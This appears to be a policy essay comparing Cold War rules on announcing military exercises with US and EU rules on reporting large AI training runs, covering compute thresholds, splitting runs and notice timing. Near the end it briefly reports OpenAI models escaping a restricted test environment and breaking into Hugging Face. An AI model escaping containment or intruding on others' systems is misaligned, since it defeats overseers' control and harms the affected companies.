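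Even this evidence has a weakness, because the Soviet leader who accepted the rules, Gorbachev, was also the one who kept them. He wanted better relations with the West, and might have opened Soviet exercises to some extent without a formal agreement. No crisis like the one in Poland in 1980–81 tested whether Moscow would keep announcing exercises when it wanted to frighten someone. The early record shows that the procedures were practical for armies and that inspectors could work without causing incidents, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the rules would constrain a government that wanted to escape them.

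### The Vienna Documents

In 1990 the same group of states replaced the Stockholm Document with a broader agreement, the Vienna Document. *Under the gun*, a European Council on Foreign Relations paper, lists revisions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011 and notes that the document, like its predecessor, is not legally binding. The table compares the rules for ordinary land exercises.

| Document | Notice period | Notice required from | Observers required from | Exercises above 40,000 troops | Inspections a state must accept per year |
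|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | Only if in the annual calendar | 3 |
| Vienna 1990 | 42 days | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only with early information, one calendar earlier | 3 |
| Vienna 1992 | 42 days | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Also no more than one every two years | 3 |
| Vienna 1994 | 42 days | Also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Unchanged | 3 |
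| Vienna 1999 | 42 days | Unchanged | Unchanged | No more than one every three years | 3 |
| Vienna 2011 | 42 days | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 3 |

The 1992 revision closed the gap that had let a state hold an exercise with many tanks and few troops without inviting observers. It also limited the number of exercises for the first time, though by then hardly any state wanted to exceed the limits. A state could hold at most six exercises a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, only three of them above 25,000, and no more than three exercises above 13,000 at the same time.

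The inspection quota never changed, but states began to use it differently. From 1994 the text no longer required an inspecting state to doubt the other's compliance. Inspections became a routine way to look at foreign armies, and Lachowski describes a persistent rush to use up the quotas in the first months of the year. If three states send routine inspections to a country by March, no state can demand another when something suspicious happens there in August. The Vienna Documents added evaluation visits, during which officers check the information that states exchange about their units. These visits have their own quota and do not replace an inspection of troops in the field.

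States rarely refused inspections. In March 2000 Uzbekistan turned down an American inspection on the date requested because it could not organise the visit in time, and in August it refused another for financial and technical reasons. Tajikistan refused a Spanish team that October. Moldova refused a German team and claimed force majeure (circumstances beyond its control), which Germany did not accept. Most other participants attributed these refusals to inexperience or lack of money. The rules gave inspecting states no way to compel a state to accept an inspection.

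### Thresholds that stood still while armies shrank

The threshold for announcing exercises fell from 13,000 to 9,000 troops in 1992, while armies were also shrinking. Under a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Hungary had to reduce its tanks from 1,345 to 835, according to a fact sheet that SIPRI published in December 1992. The tank threshold fell from 300, which was 22% of Hungary's tanks before the reduction, to 250, which was 30% of those that remained. Hungary could therefore exercise with a larger share of its tanks than before without announcing it, even though the threshold was lower.

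In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the threshold for announcing exercises to 5,000 troops or 150 tanks. Other NATO states had argued that lower thresholds would interfere with daily training. They had also argued that notices were meant to dispel fears of a militarily significant threat, and that a few thousand troops did not pose one. The proposal failed, and most states got used to reporting each year that they had nothing to announce. Lachowski notes that modern armies could by then achieve their most important goals with forces below the thresholds.

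Another proposal would have replaced the fixed troop threshold for inviting observers with a share of each state's forces, such as 10 to 15%. The threshold would have adjusted automatically as armies shrank, but it would have treated large and small states very unequally. SIPRI's fact sheet lists 24,300 troops for Denmark in 1992 and about 1.5 million for Russia. At 10%, Denmark would have had to invite observers to an exercise of 2,430 soldiers, while Russia could have held one with up to about 150,000 without inviting anyone. A large state's neighbours care about how many troops are near their border, so a percentage could only work alongside a fixed ceiling.

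A simpler proposal was for each state to announce its largest exercise of the year if none reached the threshold. Every state would then send at least one notice a year, and the system would stay in use in quiet years. The states could not agree on this either, though Turkey began doing so voluntarily in 2003.

A fixed threshold catches more training runs each year, whereas it caught fewer military exercises, but it also needs a way to be revised. The thresholds of 1992 and 1994 stayed in place because changing them required every participant to agree, including those that found the old numbers convenient. An agreement that sets a date for reviewing its thresholds, or a formula for adjusting them, does not depend on reaching that consensus again each time.

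### Dividing an exercise

The duty to give notice depends on what counts as one exercise. The Stockholm text, in the U.S. Department of State's edition, covers forces that take part in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". The Vienna Documents kept this approach. If a state trains 36,000 troops under one command, it has to give notice and invite observers. If it instead holds three exercises of 12,000 under three commands, each is below the Stockholm threshold, and the state has to do neither. The Vienna threshold of 9,000 makes avoiding notice a little harder, because the state needs five exercises instead of three.

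The notice form covers links between exercises, but only links to other notifiable ones. If every linked exercise is below the threshold, states have no form on which to declare the connection. The 1992 limit on simultaneous exercises has the same gap, since it applies only to those above 13,000 troops.

Russia's *Zapad* ("West") exercises are the usual example. Zapad-99, in June 1999, simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Lachowski reports an allegation that it involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts. Germany asked Russia for clarification under the Vienna Document, and Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the levels that required notification. The allegation and the reply could both be true, because Zapad-99 was a command and staff exercise and the thresholds cover only formations in the field.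 Russia may therefore have left out many of the troops that others counted. Switzerland asked a similar question in February 2004 and received a similar answer.

The argument about dividing exercises was most intense over Zapad 2017, which Russia and Belarus held that September. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the number that would have required them to invite observers from all the other states. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, expected more than 100,000. The high estimates included drills that Russia was holding elsewhere at about the same time, under other names and commands. Russia's defence ministry rejected her figure, stood by the declared number and described the exercise as defensive. Belarus invited some foreign observers, though the declared number did not require it to.

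Much of the gap between 12,700 and 100,000 comes from how an exercise is defined rather than how soldiers are counted. If drills under separate commands count as separate exercises, Russia could leave the other drills out of its total. A neighbour that sees the same troops moving in the same weeks against the same imagined enemy will reasonably treat the drills as one exercise. An inspection cannot settle this disagreement, because inspectors see the soldiers in one area but not the plan that connects them with soldiers in another.

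The state that gives the notice also decides how to organise its commands, so a shared command is a poor test of whether activities count as one exercise. A better definition would rest on facts that the state cannot change on paper. The threshold could apply to the total of all forces that leave their bases within a given region and period, whoever commands them. One of the proposals that failed in 1998 would have gone some way towards this by requiring notice of any unusual concentration of at least 5,000 troops outside the major training areas, no later than seven days after it began. Under a combined total, unrelated training would sometimes cross the threshold by coincidence, so states would send more notices and their neighbours would have more harmless ones to read. That drawback seems acceptable where activities are easy to divide, and a developer can split its computation among several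 training runs even more easily.

### Exercises without warning

A state does not have to divide an exercise to avoid announcing it in advance if it can call the whole exercise without warning its troops. The Vienna Documents kept the Stockholm exception for such exercises. NATO was among the first to use the exception, for its four alert exercises in 1987, and nobody seems to have objected.

Russia later used the exception on a much larger scale. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a sudden readiness test of forces in western and central Russia. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that about 150,000 troops would take part and said the test was unrelated to the crisis in Ukraine. Foreign governments had little reason to think this number too low, so the dispute was about purpose and timing. Some of the troops were probably east of the Urals, where the rules do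 not apply. Even so, the announced total was almost four times the 40,000 above which the Vienna Document requires early information. Under the literal reading of the exception, that requirement still applies, but a government can choose to act on the looser reading.

The exception removes the six weeks' notice. Once large unannounced exercises are lawful and common, neighbours also can no longer treat an unannounced concentration of troops as a warning, so they are back where they were before the rules. Small alerts do little harm, because a few thousand soldiers leaving barracks at night do not look like an invasion. The harm grows with the size of the exercise, and the Stockholm exception itself set no upper limit on size.

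The drafters could have protected advance warning by limiting the exception, for example to exercises with fewer than 17,000 troops or to two uses a year for each state. The 72-hour rule on observers is a limit of this kind, but it takes effect only after the troops are in place.

A state could also tell other governments in confidence without telling its own soldiers. Its generals would object that a secret shared with dozens of foreign ministries will not stay secret for six weeks, and they may well be right. Notifying a few named officials two or three days ahead would be easier to keep secret and would still let a neighbour distinguish a planned test from a sudden mobilisation.

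## The American rule of 2024 on declaring planned training, and its successors

The nearest thing to a Stockholm calendar for AI is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but never brought into force. It would have required companies to tell the government every three months about any very large training run they planned for the next six months.

The proposal implemented Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the department to require regular reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models, and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls, handled the work. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about the industries that national defence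 depends on. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau had already used this power in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing such models. The rule would have made the survey regular.

### What companies would have reported

Two activities counted:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second

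The example cluster has a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second, so one more chip would have made it reportable. It needs about a month to perform 10^26 operations, and a smaller cluster would need longer, so the two thresholds were quite well matched.

The bureau also set some counting conventions. Chips spend most of their training time on a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the bureau counted each such step as two operations. Otherwise a company could have halved its total by counting each step once. A cluster's stated speed had to exclude gains from sparsity, a technique of skipping zeros that lets chip makers advertise higher figures.

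The rule defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. However, the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule did not say whether to add the stages of training together. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 is reportable if the stages count as one run, but not if they count as two. European armies could likewise count exercises separately when they held them under separate commands.

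The duty applied to American citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. The definition of who was covered does not mention subsidiaries incorporated in another country.

At the time, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

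### How the filing worked

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails the bureau a notification of its reportable activities, including those planned for the following six months. A filing on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If the bureau finds a filing or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. For follow-up questions it has seven days, and it can ask for more.
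4. A company that has filed once and has nothing new to report confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop.

The first email could be very short, because the rule did not require it to give a start date, a place or a number of chips. The detail was to come from the questions, which had to cover the company's training plans and how it protected them from attack, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A Stockholm notice, by contrast, gave the size, place and dates of an exercise from the start.

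The seven confirmations are a clever feature. A company whose last notification covered the final quarter of 2025 would have had to confirm on every filing date from 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 that it had no reportable run or cluster. An employee who hides a run by not sending an email can call it an oversight, but a false signed confirmation is much harder to explain. The confirmations would also have kept the channel in use through quiet periods, as the failed European proposal to announce each state's largest exercise was meant to do. They would not have helped with a company that had never filed.

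### How much warning the government would have had

The warning depended on when a company made its decision. The cases below use 2025 dates, as if the rule had been in force.

| Company decides | Run starts | First filing that lists the run | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 April | 15 October | 15 April | 183 days |
| Before 15 April | 16 October | 15 July | 93 days |
| 16 April | 10 July | 15 July | None (5 days late) |
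| 16 April | 1 May | 15 July | None (75 days late) |

In the last case the example cluster would pass 10^26 operations around 30 May, and the company could finish the run more than six weeks before its report was due. A company that planned well ahead would have given three to six months' warning, but the rule guaranteed no minimum. It lacked two requirements, either of which would have closed most of the gap: a second notice shortly before the start, like Stockholm's 42 days, and a duty to report changes of plan between filing dates.

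Cluster reports would have helped somewhat. Assembling 100,000 chips takes more than a few weeks, so the bureau would normally have known about a new cluster before the first run on it. But the reports would have given that warning only once per cluster, and a company that already owns a cluster can start its next run much faster.

### Weak points

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the filing schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the information. Collection and storage seems the most serious issue, because companies' answers would have put the training plans, security measures and known dangerous abilities of every leading American developer in one agency's files. A foreign intelligence service would badly want those files, and the rule had companies email at least the first notification. The bureau called the information "extremely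 sensitive" but had not settled how to keep it safe.

The order directed the Commerce Department to update the thresholds as the technology changed. This avoided a problem with the Vienna Document, where one unwilling state could block a revision. But a department under political pressure could also raise the thresholds until nobody had to file.

The legal basis was open to attack too. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act so that the country could equip its armed forces. To bring the rule under the Act, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would build these models into their products, so the government had to know how many companies were developing such models and how reliable those models were. That is a plausible reason to survey the industry, but a more strained one for a permanent duty to report red-teaming results, which reads more like safety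 regulation.

### Set beside the Stockholm calendar

| | Stockholm calendar | Proposed American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Each of the 35 states | Companies and other Americans above a threshold |
| Who reads it | The other 34 states | The Bureau of Industry and Security |
| When | 15 November | Four dates a year |
| Period covered | The next calendar year | The next six months |
| Later notice before the start | 42 days ahead | None |
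| If a planned activity is missing | Above 40,000 troops, it may not take place | The company has broken a reporting rule but may still train |

The American rule covers plans for the next six months, while the Stockholm calendar could reach 13.5 months ahead. Quarterly reporting partly makes up for the shorter horizon. The Stockholm calendar became a poor guide once states began cancelling exercises, and AI companies probably change their plans at least as often as armies do, so a list that is at most three months old suits them better than an annual one.

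More importantly, as the last row of the table shows, the American rule had no constraining provision. A company could start training without waiting for the bureau's questions or approval. A company in a hurry would therefore have lost little by reporting late, apart from the risk of a penalty.

The biggest difference is who reads the filings. The bureau had to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bans disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. China's government would have seen none of the filings, and a president who wanted to exchange notices with Beijing would first have had to make that determination.

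So the rule was not a confidence-building measure, and its text might even have reduced a rival's confidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it needed the information partly to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models, and it expected that American weapons makers would have to use them to stay competitive. In its announcement, the bureau also spoke of limiting misuse by foreign adversaries, but a Chinese official could reasonably have read the proposal as an inventory of military assets.

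It would still have supplied half of what an international system needs, because a government cannot announce private companies' training runs to other governments unless the companies tell it about them first. Defence ministries in 1986 did not have this problem, because they planned the exercises themselves.

### The end of the order

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rule, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department never finished the rule, and no quarterly filings came due. The January 2024 survey was the only part of the scheme that companies had to answer.

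A president can revoke an executive order alone, and in this case no other country had standing to object. The Stockholm Document was not legally binding either, but if a state had stopped sending its calendars, the 34 others would have asked why.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far federal attitudes had shifted since 2023. The government now worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate the most capable models, which American laws call frontier models. The rules that did follow begin to apply much later in a model's life.

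| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Published safety plans and model reports, then incident reports |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Access up to 30 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Reports when a developer releases a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release |
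| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal or external use |

### State laws

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), the law mainly requires large developers to publish documents on how they follow good safety practice and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report dangers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties. As signed, it requires developers to report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, but does not require them to announce a training run.

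New York and Illinois have since passed laws of the same kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither a safety framework nor an incident report would tell the state that a particular run is about to start, although a framework may well describe what a company does during training and a report could concern a model still in training.

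Whistleblower protection may come closest in practice to advance announcement, because an engineer who believes a planned run is dangerous can report it before it begins. But this depends on one person's courage, and it produces no regular record that anyone could check for a missing announcement.

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gave the federal government a role again. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials are to use a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes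 that the order does not impose licensing or compulsory clearance.

It has still had real force. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's statement that, at the government's request, it was starting GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. The model already existed when the government stepped in, and OpenAI launched it broadly in July after the administration agreed.

If the example cluster trains a model for 90 days and the company then spends 60 days on further training and tests before release, access 30 days before release comes 120 days after the run began. Under the 2024 rule, a company that planned the same run well in advance would have reported it 93 to 183 days before the start. The government would have heard about the model seven to ten months earlier, although it would have had nothing to test.

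That last point explains why lawmakers prefer release as the trigger. Officials can examine a finished model, whereas a notice of training gives them only an operation count and a date. Release also exposes the public to the model. But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief can copy the parameters as soon as they exist. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A duty that begins at release comes too late for models that do this during testing. The European Union instead tied its notice to the training computation.

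### The three federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* grew out of a June 2026 draft that, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, would have made large developers publish safety reports before deploying new models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, says the bill's transparency reports are due when a developer releases a new model.

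Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains that the July bill would also create a public register of frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners and report incidents within 72 hours. The register would show which companies work at this scale but not what they plan to train or when, so it would not provide the kind of advance notice that the Stockholm Document required for military exercises.

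One power in the bill does apply during training. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, says that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. But an unannounced run on the example cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about a month. To act before then, the Secretary would have to learn of the run some other way, judge the risk of an unfinished model and issue the order. A duty to give notice would make this power much more useful.

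Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger ones appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new ones on the same subjects.

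Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a license before releasing an advanced model. This is the strictest control of release in any of the bills, but a developer could complete a training run of any size before applying.

The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would apply at an earlier stage. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. They would presumably hear about a large run in advance, but as a by-product of their access.

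The draft also contains the provision closest to Stockholm's limits on large exercises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing a model. Computing power is the obvious input to limit. If the center required such a limit, a company would have to declare the most computation it intended to use before using it, and officials would learn the scale of its plans, though not necessarily the date of any run. In one respect the limit would be stricter than the Stockholm rules, which let a state hold an exercise of any size if it had announced it early enough.

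Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to announce a training run in any of the three bills. Their comparison is too brief to rule out a filing requirement, but the sponsors have clearly focused on approval, testing and standards. The power to set bounds would also arrive slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the center probably could not ask a company how much computation it planned to use until July 2028.

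## The European duty to give notice, and when a developer knows enough to give it

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that want to offer a very large AI model in the European Union to give notice of it, in many cases around the time training begins. This includes American and Chinese companies.

Article 51 of the Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. If training such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and therefore carries "systemic risk". The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

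The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from when the model passes the threshold or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can turn the duty into advance notice, but the Act does not define when something "becomes known".

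The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the clause. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, the developer estimates all the computation the model will need. The Act's preamble assumes that it can, because companies allocate computing power in advance.
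2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of its actual and expected use, and notifies the Commission if the model is going to cross the threshold after all.
4. The developer may argue in its notice that the model presents no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

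The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, the developer gives the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it reached that estimate. It does not have to give a start date, a place or the size of the cluster, all of which have counterparts in the Stockholm form. An official cannot tell from the estimate whether training has yet to start or has already ended. The Act also has no constraining provision, so a developer may start the run on the day it sends the notice, or earlier.

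### What the Commission counts as one model

The European Commission's guidelines, unlike the American proposal of 2024, make clear that a developer must add the stages of training together. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider later does to the model.

The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

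| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests of the model, including red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Synthetic data generated and then discarded during selection | Failed experiments whose results the developer throws away |
| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training of a parent model that this one learns to imitate |
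| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. But in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the developer can leave the computation used to train the parent out of the smaller model's total. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and sells a distilled model that took 8 × 10^24. The distilled model is below the threshold, and although the parent is above it, the duty to notify falls on companies that place a model on the market. The Act's definition also leaves out models used only for research and development before they are placed on the market.

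The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others. But a developer that trains a very large model outside Europe, purely to speed up its own research, probably doesn't have to give notice. A rival government may fear such a model more than one it can buy access to.

Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore end up using 1.04 × 10^25, so under the guidelines it should keep tracking the total. A bigger problem is that Article 52 does not appear to require a second notice for a model that has already passed the threshold. A company could notify the Commission of a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later use ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning. It would have to update its documentation and risk assessment, but the Commission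 might not hear of the larger run before the run started. For much the same reason, the American exercise Certain Challenge did not break the Stockholm rules when it grew larger than forecast in 1988.

**When another company modifies the model**, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original carried systemic risk, the second company must then send its own notice. If it does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the example cluster reaches in 23 hours.

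The Commission chose a share because changing a large model takes more computation than changing a small one, even with the same amount of new data. But a third of the computation used for the largest models is a lot. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, another company could add 3 × 10^25 without sending a notice, which is three times the amount that requires one for a new model. The European proposal to invite observers at a fixed share of each army had the same weakness. The Commission expects few companies to reach the one-third limit now and says it may change its approach.

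### Notices and enforcement so far

No public count of the notices seems to exist. The Commission expected companies that were already training or planning models with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of that date, but it could not fine them until a year later. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. An up-to-date list would show outsiders which models the Commission knows about, but not when it learned of them.

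Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes, have a model recalled from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. If a company never sends its notice, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company for not sending it.

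The Commission's AI Office, which handles this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn of a model that a company had not given notice of. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned the power to restrict or recall models when a journalist asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents.

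Those incidents also exposed a limit of the Act. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that the case was legally unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission may therefore know about a model before training starts but have uncertain authority over it until the company offers it to customers.

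### How many notices the Commission can use

The office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, and the newsletter reports about 40 in the safety unit in early October. How much a team of this size can do with each notice depends heavily on how many it receives.

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed analysis of the European threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They projected how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP at three dates from August 2025 to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for an office to plan around. They advise using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also recommend raising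 it to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably carry no systemic risk.

A unit of 40 people has two people per model if there are 20 models, but with 200 it has only one for every five and would file most notices without examining them. This is a good argument for a high threshold if officials are to examine every model. It is weaker if they only need to know that a run is coming, because a short notice takes little time to read.

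A developer does not know what its competitors are planning, so it could not tell whether its own run would fall under a threshold defined as "the top 20". The regulator therefore has to choose a number of FLOP that covers roughly the right number of models, and keep adjusting it. With training computation growing four- to fivefold a year, Erben and colleagues calculate that a threshold meant to last six months must allow for a doubling of computation. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also considered tying it automatically to the largest known run, for instance at a tenth of its size, but warn that developers would find this hard to plan around and that leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

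The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it does not need unanimous agreement, a requirement that kept the Vienna thresholds in place for decades. It does not seem to have used this power yet, and the threshold remains 10^25.

### The six points at which a developer learns more

Erben and colleagues take up the question the Act leaves open, when a developer can reasonably be said to know that a model will cross the threshold. They divide development into six points:

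| Point | Time relative to the start of training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, the most computing power it could have |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The model's architecture, a rough number of parameters, the amount of data, a preliminary plan |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested architecture and the settings for training |
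| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration, with computing power reserved and the training software in place |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| 6. Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The exact total |

Scaling experiments are small training runs that let the developer predict how a much larger one will go. They narrow the estimate considerably, because the developer learns how efficiently its chips will work and whether the design is sound.

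A developer can make a usable estimate of the computation before training because it chooses the main quantities itself. For most language models, the number of operations (FLOP) is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters (all of them active) and 52 trillion tokens needs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the example cluster 90 days. The formula is quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

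The paper proposes that developers give notice at point 4, when they commit resources. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but has yet to do most of the computation. The design may still change a great deal at points 1 and 2, and the method may change even during the scaling experiments. At point 5 the regulator can no longer influence how the run begins, and at point 6 it has an exact figure but can no longer prevent anything. The paper acknowledges that point 4 leaves regulators little time to prepare.

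The lead time is not entirely clear, because the study gives several figures. The table of six points gives days to two weeks. The summary says that developers would typically be certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, and elsewhere that they finalise the allocation of computing power three to four weeks before it. The authors had little public information and relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, so the shorter and longer figures may each be right for different companies.

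They also want a much fuller notice than the Commission's guidelines require. At point 4, they argue, the developer could supply:

- the type and number of chips for each stage of training, and possibly the network between them
- expected utilisation, based on the scaling experiments, and the numerical precision of the calculations
- the method behind the estimate, with its assumptions about architecture, data and hardware failures
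- the shortest and longest duration the developer considers plausible
- a timeline with milestones and an expected end date

Parts B and C of the Stockholm notice covered similar information about an exercise. An official could multiply the number of chips by their speed and the duration of the run to check the declared total, and would know when to expect the finished model. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, especially the architecture and the amount of data. The study considers hardware figures less sensitive, which suggests that a notice meant for wider circulation should start with those.

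Erben and colleagues would follow this first notice with a more detailed one once training is complete and another when the model is final. They add that developers who train a model continuously, without a distinct run, would need a different trigger.

### Where 42 days falls

Notice given 42 days (six weeks) ahead, as in the Stockholm Document, would fall at the very beginning of the scaling experiments on the study's timeline, when many developers would still be settling the architecture. That is four weeks before the earliest date the table gives for committing resources, and two to three weeks before the earliest date the summary gives. A developer that had to give a precise total 42 days ahead would often get it wrong.

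Under Article 52, however, the developer needs to know only that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and for the largest runs that is much easier to know than the total. Suppose a company plans the 90-day run on the example cluster, at 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if its estimate is four times too high, the model will use 7.8 × 10^25, almost eight times the threshold. The company could tell the Commission at point 2, and perhaps when it planned the cluster, that the next model would certainly be notifiable. It would need the scaling experiments to establish this only if it planned a run close to the threshold, for example at 1.1 × 10^25.

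The study's case for point 4 is therefore strongest for runs near the threshold and weakest for the runs that governments would most want to know about. For those runs, 42 days' notice looks feasible if the developer may give a range, such as 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and corrects it once the scaling experiments are done. The main uncertainty 42 days ahead is whether and when the run will happen. Armies faced the same uncertainty about their exercises, and the Stockholm Document let them change or cancel a planned exercise.

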